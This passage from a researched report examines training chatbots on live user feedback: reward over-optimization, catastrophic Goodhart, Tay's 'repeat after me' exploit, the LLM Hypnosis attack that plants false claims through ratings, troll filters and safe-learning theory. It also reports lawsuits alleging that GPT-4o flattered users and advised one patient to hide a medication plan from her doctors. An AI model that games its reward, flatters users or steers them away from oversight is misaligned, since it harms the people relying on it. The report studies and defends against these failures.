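Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimization reduces it. The team chose the best-of-N formula using N up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels delayed the decline or made it smaller.

If α is 1 and β is 0.5, quality under reinforcement learning peaks at 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. By 55 nats, the gain has disappeared.

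Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because training leads the model to write replies unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the labelled data, the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, even those that are far too long. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the decline alone. If they are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, quality rises less than the score, but it still rises.

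*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. The effect of the chatbot's own size is less clear. Gao and colleagues found little effect, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that they tested only two sizes.

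Continual training might avoid the decline by collecting fresh labels as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the gold score. In the example above, four rounds would allow a peak gain four times as high. This assumes every round is as productive as the first.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of training on a 410-million-parameter chatbot, again using a larger reward model in place of people, and found smaller benefits. The most reliable approach combined the labels from all rounds and restarted training from the original chatbot each time. Even then, improvements levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimization remained.

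When each round instead continued from the latest chatbot, the divergence built up and the chatbot didn't recover from earlier over-optimization. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Each round was long and had only a weak KL penalty, so shorter rounds might work better. Cursor updates its model much more often, and its description suggests that each update adjusts the weights of the current version. If so, Cursor gets fresh data but not the protection that restarting provides.

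In all these experiments, true quality meant the score from the same gold model that supplied the labels. With live feedback, the labels may also fail to reflect what people really want, and collecting more hearts would not correct that. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave this problem out.

### Rare replies with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to limit the damage from a faulty reward if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above *x* falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*, so very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

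Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular nonsensical reply, which the reward model mistakenly scores 1,000 points above average. If training makes this reply appear 1% of the time and changes nothing else, the average score rises by 10 points. The KL divergence from the original chatbot is only 0.08 nats, since 99% of the replies are the same as before. A penalty of 1 point per nat would therefore subtract only 0.08 points from the 10-point gain.

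If scores are normally distributed, the same trick gains little. A one-in-a-million reply scores about 4.8 standard deviations above average, so using it 1% of the time raises the average score by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Improving all replies slightly could raise it by as much as 0.4 at the same distance.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence from the original model, while being no more useful than the original. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence can make the model arbitrarily useful.

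The scores of two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed. In a search for text that one of the models would score very highly, using the best result 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The proof shows that bad solutions exist but doesn't show that training would find them. But errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, so light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome.

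A thumbs-up gives a reward of at most 1, and a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. The reward stays bounded if training maximizes the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, but not if it maximizes the raw score *r* from which the reward model computes that probability. Rewards based on time spent or messages sent could also have heavy tails, since a few people may use a product far more than everyone else.

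Even with bounded rewards, a small average divergence can hide a large change for a few users. Suppose a one-in-a-million reply becomes certain, a divergence of 13.8 nats, but only for the 2% of users who reward it. The average over all users is then 0.28 nats, less than half the limit for a single best-of-four selection.

### Comparison with checkable tasks

Current models also learn from tasks that a program can check, which provide far more feedback per attempt. A model that solves 20% of its coding problems needs 500,000 attempts to collect 100,000 successes, whereas Meta's 100,000 hearts came from 100 million replies. A developer can also have the model attempt the same problem many times, while a user normally reacts to one reply or not at all.

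A reward model reduces this difference because it can score replies without asking anyone. With four replies per prompt, Han and colleagues' 10,000 steps involved roughly 5 million replies. Training ran on 256 high-end processors for one to two days, or about 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours for all three rewards together. But errors in the reward model limit how long such training stays useful, while a well-designed test stays accurate for longer.

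User feedback probably influences coding models less than simulated environments do, since Jackson and colleagues describe those environments as the main way to train such models. The balance may differ for companion chatbots, because few of their conversations have an answer that a program can check. No company has published how much each kind of training changed the same model.

### What the published figures allow

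| Company | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (hearts) | Reward weights, N, approximate number of steps, number of labels, live results | Final KL divergence, strength of the KL penalty |
| Cursor (Composer) | Length of a cycle, rough amount of data per cycle, some live results | Reward weights, KL divergence, number of updates |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o) | Use of ratings in training and of A/B tests in release decisions | Weight of the ratings, number of labels, KL divergence, A/B results |

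Meta's figures give a rough lower limit on the divergence between the version with no heart reward and the one with the larger heart-reward weight. If the two answered similar prompts, the rise in "bye" replies from 0.72% to 2.8% alone requires a divergence of at least 0.017 nats. The true divergence must be larger, because the chatbot's tone changed too. Still, a visible exploit needed only about 3% of the divergence that one best-of-four selection allows.

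A single update appears to exert weak pressure when a company mixes user feedback with other rewards. Even with Meta's larger weight, hearts remained rare, and users kept Composer's edits only slightly more often after live training. The total pressure over many updates is much less certain. In the earlier example of 100 small updates, it could be from 1 to 100 nats, and neither Cursor nor OpenAI has published the figures needed to narrow such a range for its own models.

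Pressure can be much stronger when one live metric decides which version a company releases. Suppose a company trains eight versions and releases the one with the most return visits. If the test is accurate, the winner will be 1.42 standard deviations above the average version. If each new set of eight versions varies around the previous winner by the same amount, five such releases would raise return visits by about seven times the original standard deviation. In practice, noisy tests and shrinking differences between versions would reduce this gain.

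A KL penalty does not stop the company from selecting versions this way, because it only limits how far each version moves during training. Han and colleagues recommend using their heart predictor to approve releases only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mainly favour a positive tone. Such checks help only if they can overrule the live metric, and OpenAI's checks did not overrule it in April 2025.

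## Tay and other systems steered by their users

Some users give feedback to change a system rather than to judge its replies. The most famous case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later. There is only weak public evidence for the claim, often made, that Tay proves a system trained on live users will pick up their worst habits. Later experiments explain much better how a few users can change a shared model.

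### Tay's 16 hours online

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It wrote like a 19-year-old American and was meant for people aged 18 to 24. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reports that Microsoft wanted to study "conversational understanding" and to repeat the success of XiaoIce, its chatbot in China.

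The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the attack from public posts. At 11:00 on launch day, someone started a thread about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. For hours, the board's users provoked the chatbot more or less at random. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan.

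Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune that Tay was soon denying the Holocaust and insulting a well-known game developer. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets and then took the chatbot offline. By then, Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

The company's explanation changed over the next two days. Its first statement said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which suggested that Tay had learned from its abusers. On Friday, Peter Lee, Microsoft's vice president in charge of research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company now blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a "vulnerability", which Lee attributed to a "critical oversight". The Washington Post noted that Lee didn't say what Microsoft had overlooked. He said the company had stress-tested Tay, specifically to make talking to it a positive experience.

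### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

Many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copies of text that users had told it to repeat, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). A program can do this without learning. In a second post, Exploring Possibility Space (2016) found similar commands in ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, and inferred, without access to Tay's code, that Microsoft had used ALICE's library of hand-written rules or a similar one. The blogger had first claimed that the repeated text also entered Tay's language system and came up again in later conversations, but he withdrew this within hours because he could find no examples.

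Tay wrote other offensive tweets without a command. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". It may have learned this from trolls, but a program trained on a large body of public text can also produce such a sentence by combining words that often occur together. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft had built Tay with anonymized public data and material written by professional comedians.

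MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes an abusive reply that Tay sent a reporter on launch day, after the reporter mildly teased it about pop singers. Bad training text could explain this reply as well as trolling could. The Verge found that Tay had both praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner without being told to do either. This looks more like a system drawing on a jumble of existing text than one that trolls had trained to hold a consistent view.

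Tay may not have changed any weights while it was online. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, explain that Tay used technology from XiaoIce, which stored conversations, searched them for similar situations and ranked the possible answers. Such a system could reuse a troll's words just by storing them. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website promised that chatting would make it smarter and "more personalized for you". This could mean no more than keeping notes about each user.

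Microsoft never published how Tay learned, so outsiders can't tell how much, if anything, it learned in those 16 hours. This makes Tay weaker evidence about online learning than its fame suggests. Later writers are often more confident. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, for example, states as fact that the attack skewed Tay's training data and that Tay then repeated the abuse to innocent users. Microsoft could test this by comparing Tay's replies to uninvolved users before and after the attack. If Tay learned from the trolls, abuse should have become more common in those replies.

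### Why a few users can be enough

A developer quoted on Exploring Possibility Space describes a simpler, unverified case. A small chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after the developer switched it on, and based on the logs, the likely source was one particularly abusive user. Months later, the chatbot still occasionally made such remarks.

If a user gets a chatbot to say something false, normally only that user sees it. But if the developer trains the model on that conversation, every user gets the updated model. The user's influence then depends on how much other feedback there is on the same subject. Suppose a developer collects a million ratings, and one person supplies 200 of them, all about an obscure company. Those are 0.02% of all the ratings, but they may be the only ones about that company. On a subject with 20,000 other ratings, 200 more would make up only about 1%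 of the total.

Attackers can corrupt either the training text or its labels, and MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* includes both in its definition of data poisoning. When a developer trains a model on what users write, an attacker can supply the text directly. For instance, Tencent's CodeBuddy learns from the code programmers leave in their files, so a malicious programmer could leave bad code there, although the company's filters might remove it.

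Users can still steer a model that learns from their ratings, because they also write the prompts, and a prompt can make an unlikely reply common. Without that influence, ratings should protect the model against claims it would almost never make, since the model writes the replies and users can't reward one it never gives.

### Planting claims with ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attack based on this weakness. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up to the false one and a thumbs-down to the true one. The choice is random because the attacker can reward the false claim only if the model sometimes makes it, but training would have little to reinforce if the model always made it. In a stronger version, the attacker adds the question whose answer they want to corrupt, so that training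 connects the false claim with that question.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, with KTO on 2,000 examples. The attack supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. The researchers then questioned the model without the instruction to choose at random.

| What the attack planted | Choosing between two answers | Answering an open question |
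|---|---|---|
| Facts about an imaginary animal, the "wag" | False answers rose from 5% to 65% | Little effect, even with 2,000 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | False answers rose from 34% to 80.7% | Little effect, even with 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Code that skips a security check | Insecure answers rose to 53% | 60% of answers were insecure |

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements, so the open questions are a better guide to what users would see. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave the planted answer to only 16% of open questions. The insecure code was much easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train a model to favour something it can already do than to replace its existing knowledge with a new claim.

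In the two-choice tests on financial news, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ratings on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and don't cancel the effect.

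The attack hardly changed the model's scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who checked only the new version's capabilities would have missed the attack.

The training method made a large difference, although the paper calls the results for KTO and DPO "comparable". In the two-choice test, planting facts about the wag had an effect of about 11% with DPO, compared with 65% with KTO. The DPO-trained model gave the planted answer to 5% of open questions.

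It is also uncertain whether the attack would work on a large commercial chatbot. The person in the earlier example would supply 200 of a million ratings, a share 50 times smaller than the smallest one tested. The researchers did not test reward models that combine ratings with other signals, as Meta's does. When they asked GPT-5, a much stronger model, to choose at random, it produced the false statement 43% of the time, but they could not train it on the resulting ratings.

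Frequent updates would probably help an attacker. With a new version every five hours, the attacker could see whether an attempt had worked and try a different prompt the same day. Updates every three months would give the attacker four chances a year and the developer more time to notice the pattern.

### Separating helpful users from trolls

Meta studied a defence in 2022, when it released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot meant to improve through conversations with the public. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, report that crowdworkers rated 31% of a sample of users' messages as poor, for example off topic or nonsensical. The crowdworkers rated 42% of those messages, or about 13% of the whole sample, as rude or inappropriate.

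The team tested its defences on a simpler task, training a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Half of the simulated users were helpers, who labelled every message correctly. The others were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier made errors on 4% of test messages with helpers only, and on 31% when trolls were included.

One defence gives each label a score for trustworthiness:

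score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that a model trained without this example gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and two users each submit a label with an f of 0.4. If g is 0.9 for the first user and 0.2 for the second, their labels score 0.65 and 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, the developer would keep the first label and discard the second.

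This method reduced the error rate to 15%. The best result, 12%, came from removing every label given by the most suspicious users and then removing individual suspicious labels given by the others. Judging labels one at a time reduced it only to 19%. Looking at a user's whole record helps because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. In a smaller test on 527 real BlenderBot 3 messages, using the sender's other messages also made bad ones easier to identify.

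The best filter caught 83% of the wrong labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were wrong. Since 40% of all labels were wrong, it must have removed nearly half of the correct ones. This was worthwhile with so many trolls, but when there were none, the filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

None of the methods helped against "gaslight trolls", who submitted only subtle unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. The best filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because nobody had labelled similar messages correctly, so the filter had nothing to compare them with. An attacker who rates answers about an imaginary animal or an obscure company might escape detection for the same reason.

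### How defences silence honest minorities

The filters above are a form of rater reputation, which gives more weight to users whose past feedback looks reliable. An attacker can earn a good reputation by rating honestly before starting the attack. Reputation systems can also penalize honest users who disagree with most people. For example, someone whose friends habitually greet one another with mock insults may correctly label those messages safe. A classifier trained on other people's labels may disagree with most of that person's labels, and the filter may then discard all of them. Ju and colleagues measured how many correct labels their filters removed but not which groups had supplied them.

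A developer can also limit how many ratings one account contributes to each update. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 40 accounts to submit 200 ratings. But the limit also reduces the influence of small groups of active users. If 20 speakers of a minority language each rate 100 answers, the limit cuts their contribution from 2,000 ratings to 100, while almost all the ratings from a language with a million occasional raters still count.

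Robust aggregation means combining ratings so that a few extreme ones can't change the result much. Suppose 90 people give a type of reply 8 points out of 10, and ten people give it 1 point. The mean is 7.3, but the median is 8, as if the ten had agreed with everyone else. This is useful if the ten are trolls, but if these replies insult their religion, the median hides a real problem.

Delaying updates gives staff time to look for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of nearly identical prompts. A delay would not have prevented Tay's worst tweets, since the "repeat after me" command worked immediately. Delay also holds back urgent corrections and means training on older data, which Cursor tries to avoid. A sudden wave of similar complaints may also be genuine. Blind users might report on the same day that a new version no longer describes images properly, and their messages could look like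 a coordinated campaign.

A more specific defence would be to ignore ratings of replies that mostly copy text from the user's prompt. This might stop the attack by Hillel and colleagues, because its prompts contain the false claim, but the researchers did not test any defences. The defence would also discard honest ratings from people who use a chatbot to edit their own writing, since a good reply reuses most of their words.

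### When most users push the same way

Approval from ordinary users can also steer a model, as the ChatGPT sycophancy update showed, but defences against attackers are poorly suited to preventing this. A poisoning attack usually involves a few people with unusual prompts and a specific aim. Users who reward flattery are numerous, their conversations are normal, and most of them aren't trying to change the model. A filter that looks for unusual behaviour is therefore more likely to remove feedback from users who object to flattery than from those who reward it.

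Robust aggregation, which is meant to limit the influence of trolls, could make the problem worse. Suppose 60 out of 100 users prefer praise for a weak business plan, and 40 prefer criticism. A reward model fitted to all their votes would score praise about 0.4 points higher. If the developer first replaced the votes with the majority's choice, praise would win every comparison, and the reward model would learn a much larger gap.

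Some steering falls between an attack and ordinary use. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, publishers and political parties adapted their posts to it without hacking Facebook or pretending to be ordinary users. A company could ask its customers to give a thumbs-up whenever a chatbot recommends its products. Many of those customers might sincerely like the products, so even if the developer could perfectly detect dishonest ratings, it would still have to decide how much these customers' ratings should count.

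## Errors that cannot be undone

A developer who discovers that trolls or flattered users have steered a model can discard their ratings and retrain it, but can't undo the conversations people have already had with it. Developers who train in a sandbox don't have this problem, because they can reset it.

### What a reset does

Suppose a coding model in a sandbox deletes a customer database. The software records a failure, restores the database and lets the model try again, so the model can learn from the mistake and loses only one attempt. The developer can also start several attempts from exactly the same situation and compare the results.

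With live users, each situation happens once. Someone who has read a bad answer remembers it when they write the next message, and the developer can't find out how the same person would have reacted to a better one. An A/B test measures the average difference between two versions, but it doesn't undo the effects on the people who got the worse one.

### Traps and regret

Researchers often describe this kind of learning as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A trap is a state, or a group of states, that the learner can never leave. Regret is how much less reward the learner earns than a reference policy that starts from the same state. A good learning method keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average regret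 per step falls toward zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give an example with two actions in which no method can guarantee regret that is small relative to the length of the run. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to tell which is which. Suppose the good action earns 1 point per step and the bad one earns 0, for 1,000 steps. A learner that picks the first action with probability *p* has an expected regret of 1,000(1 − *p*) if the first action is the good one, and 1,000*p* if the second is. Whatever the value of *p*, at least one of these is 500 or more. A longer run doesn't help, because the worst-case expected regret over *T* steps is at least *T*/2.

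Now suppose a reset returns the learner to the start every ten steps. The learner guesses, loses ten points if it guesses wrong, and chooses correctly from then on. Its expected regret is 5 points whether it runs for 1,000 steps or a million.

A learner can also lose reward by refusing to experiment. For example, a familiar action might earn half a point per step, while an untried one leads permanently to either 1 point or 0 per step. Over 1,000 steps, a learner that never tries the new action misses out on 500 points if it is good, and one that tries it immediately loses 500 if it is bad.

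These figures are worst cases for a learner that starts with no knowledge. A language model's training data includes many descriptions of overdoses and deleted databases, so it has relevant knowledge before deployment. But this knowledge protects users only if later training preserves the caution associated with it. In Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy conversations, training on approval failed to preserve that caution.

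Some definitions of regret don't penalize a learner for entering a bad state it cannot leave. Plaut and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes compare a learner only with the best policy from the states it has reached. A stuck learner then counts as a success, because no action available in that state would do better. A company makes a similar comparison when it asks only which version its current users prefer. If an earlier version made some of those users dependent, the comparison doesn't count that dependence as a harm.

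### Learning without resets

Reset-free reinforcement learning lets a learner continue from wherever its last attempt ended. A robot that knocks over a cup must set it upright before it can practise pouring again. Theoretical guarantees for this kind of learning usually assume that the learner can get from any state to any other. Suppose the learner in the two-action example can walk back from the bad state in 20 steps. A wrong guess then loses it about 20 points instead of 1,000. The guarantee weakens as the way back gets longer, and it disappears if there is none.

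A second approach makes the learner pessimistic. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that assigns probabilities to many models of how the world works. The agent selects the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

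Suppose a chatbot could adopt a new style of advice. It assigns 90% probability to a model in which the new style is worth 0.9 points, and 10% to a model in which it does lasting harm and is worth 0.1. The familiar style is worth 0.6 in both. An ordinary agent compares averages, 0.82 against 0.6, and switches. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.8 also switches, because the first model's probability already exceeds 0.8. With β at 0.95, it must consider both models, so it compares the new style's worst value, 0.1, with 0.6 and keeps the familiar style.

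Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. The agent defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than the agent's own cautious plan would. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that for a broad class of events, a high enough β makes it very unlikely that the agent will ever be the first to cause one, even if nobody listed that event as dangerous.

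The proof requires that the true world is among the models the agent considers, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculations are intractable in general. The guarantee also covers only unprecedented events. A chatbot's logs would already contain many cases of flattery and dependence, so the guarantee would not rule them out.

A third line of work studies when an agent should ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the reward at each step as the chance of avoiding an irreparable error, and multiply these chances together. Small risks therefore compound, and an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without such an error.

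The paper first shows that, in general, an agent either keeps asking the mentor forever or, in the worst case, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It then shows that both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking fall to zero under two further conditions. First, the mentor's policy must come from a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. Second, the agent must be able to transfer advice between similar situations, an assumption called local generalization. Using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x must add a risk of at most L × (the distance between x and x′), where L is a constant.

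The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, in environments with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. Its agent needs no prior knowledge of the environment. But the bound on its total regret over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, reducing the bound to an average of a tenth of a point per step takes 10,000 steps when n is 1 and 10²² when n is 10. Describing a conversation probably takes many more than ten dimensions.

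The similarity assumption is also hard to satisfy for chatbots. "Can I stop taking my vitamin D?" and "Can I stop taking my seizure medication?" differ by only a few words, but a mentor's answer to the first could be fatal if applied to the second, so a useful measure of distance must put them far apart.

Supplying enough mentors is another problem. A chatbot that sends 100 million replies a day and refers one in 10,000 to a person needs 10,000 expert answers daily, most of them quickly. This could be affordable for medical emergencies, but it is less clear who should answer questions about a business plan or a quarrel with a sister.

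### The case for live training as a safety tool

Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes situations in which the absence of resets is much less alarming. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Among other things, this requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from humans.

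If the stakes are low, developers don't have to foresee every difficult case, because they can train on cases as they arise. When users start asking about something new, the model may answer badly for a while, but it improves as the new data comes in, and the bad answers do little harm in total.

Christiano's formal version measures each decision by its effect on everything that follows, assuming that the system behaves well from then on. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change this value, and let k be the delay, in decisions, before training can take account of it. The goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned model, below a constant times

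ρ × k × √T

Suppose one decision can lose at most 0.01 points and the delay is 100 decisions. Ignoring the constant, the loss over a million decisions is at most 1,000 points, an average of 0.001 points per decision. As the system runs longer, the total loss grows but the average shrinks.

The strongest practical case for live training follows from k. Suppose a chatbot sends 100 million replies a day and one in a million contains a serious but correctable fault. If the next update fixes the fault, about 21 people receive a faulty reply before then on Cursor's five-hour schedule. With a major update every ten weeks or so, as for GPT-4o, about 7,000 do. A model that never changes produces 100 faulty replies a day for as long as people use it. No sandbox covers everything the public will ask, so a developer that refuses to learn from live use also leaves some people with errors it could have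 corrected.

This argument is sound under its assumptions, and it fits the steady gains that Dong, Ye and colleagues saw in text games, where the feedback was accurate. Christiano's formal argument likewise assumes that developers have a perfect objective. He concedes that neural networks don't meet the conditions for the usual proof, but he expects roughly the same result to hold. He also presents low stakes as a simpler problem to solve first and doesn't claim that real deployments are low-stakes.

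Most individual replies after the ChatGPT update of April 2025 were low-stakes, and the difficulty was that the objective rewarded flattery. This is hard to reconcile with the view of a commenter on his post, who goes further than he does and considers the low-stakes problem mostly solved by current techniques.

### When errors do not correct themselves

The formula's limit gives no protection when one decision can do lasting damage. If a single reply can lose 10,000 points instead of 0.01, the limit for the same million decisions is a billion points. ρ is small for an assistant that can only suggest a restaurant, but not for one that can send money, delete files or advise on medication.

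When harms are slow, each step may be tiny, but the delay is long. If a fault in code takes six months to appear, Cursor could train about 875 more versions before getting feedback about it. The relevant k is the time until someone notices the harm plus the time to retrain, and faster updates shorten only the retraining time. Christiano acknowledges that useful feedback on some decisions may arrive years later. He also describes a world that has many safeguards against sudden change but still deteriorates "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans can't understand.

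Some failures never show up in user feedback. The simulated customers who thanked an assistant for a task it had failed couldn't see the database, so training on millions of their thanks would not have revealed the failure. People who leave a product because it harmed them stop rating it, as do people who die, and a log of conversations doesn't show whether a user died or cancelled a subscription.

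### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back ChatGPT for everyone by restoring a saved copy of the model's weights. The rollback could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice, such as quitting a job or sending an angry message.

GPT-4o itself remained in ChatGPT until August 2025, when OpenAI removed it during the release of GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that users objected strongly, some because they had become attached to the model, and that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. In its later retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said these users had wanted more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

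OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after its first attempt. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. If ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people. *OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again* (TechRadar, 2026) reports renewed anger, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to recreate the model themselves.

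Users' attachment to a model makes its mistakes harder to correct, because the users most affected by its style are the ones most likely to demand it back. Their attachment doesn't prove that the model harmed them. A novelist who has worked with one model for a year loses something real when the company retires it, and the company has good reason to listen to such complaints. According to TechRadar, OpenAI believed that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had dealt with most of these users' concerns. If so, users' fondness for one model helped shape its successors, and that influence remained after the original was retired.

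### Deaths, lawsuits and what is known

The most serious claims about GPT-4o concern deaths. On 26 August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's claim that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. The same day, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve.

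Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge put this suit and similar ones into one coordinated proceeding. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. The motion that led to the order describes five wrongful death cases involving people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which warns that the motion is a partisan document. Coordination lets one judge manage shared questions and evidence, but it does not decide whether the claims are true.

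One of the coordinated cases concerns Suzanne Adams, who may never have used ChatGPT. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Lawsuits claim that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop one of these lawsuits, so the claim can continue but has not been decided. Whatever a court concludes about the cause, OpenAI could not have learned of the harm to Adams from any rating Soelberg gave.

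There is more detailed evidence about Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in October. Their central allegation is that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026).

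Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026), a Swedish news report, summarises a New York Times review of more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. Wan worried before job interviews that her medication affected her speech. The chatbot produced schedules to take her from 400 milligrams a day to zero within weeks. When she described confusion and episodes like her earlier seizures, it attributed them to her brain adjusting. The Times counted at least 158 times that she expressed concern. She sent her last message two days before OpenAI retired the model.

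The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her blood contained about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level of the drug. The messages show what ChatGPT wrote, but the claims that its advice caused her death and that OpenAI is legally responsible remain allegations. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models were better at recognising emergencies.

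If the messages are as reported, the case casts doubt on learners that rely on asking a mentor for help. Wan had someone who could fill that role, an epilepsy specialist who later told the newspaper that taking her off a drug that was clearly working would have been malpractice. According to the lawsuit, the chatbot advised her to keep the plan from her doctor, so the doctor who could have corrected the error didn't know about it. The reports don't establish whether training on users' ratings made this behaviour more likely.

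The number of claims has kept growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three suits that month, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

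### Changes outside the model

Live systems also change the institutions and text that later systems depend on. Facebook could reverse its 2018 ranking change in a day, but the publishers and political parties that adapted to it may have hired staff and built audiences around angry posts, so they have reasons to keep posting them. Readers keep their habits too. X users who turned off the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts it had led them to.

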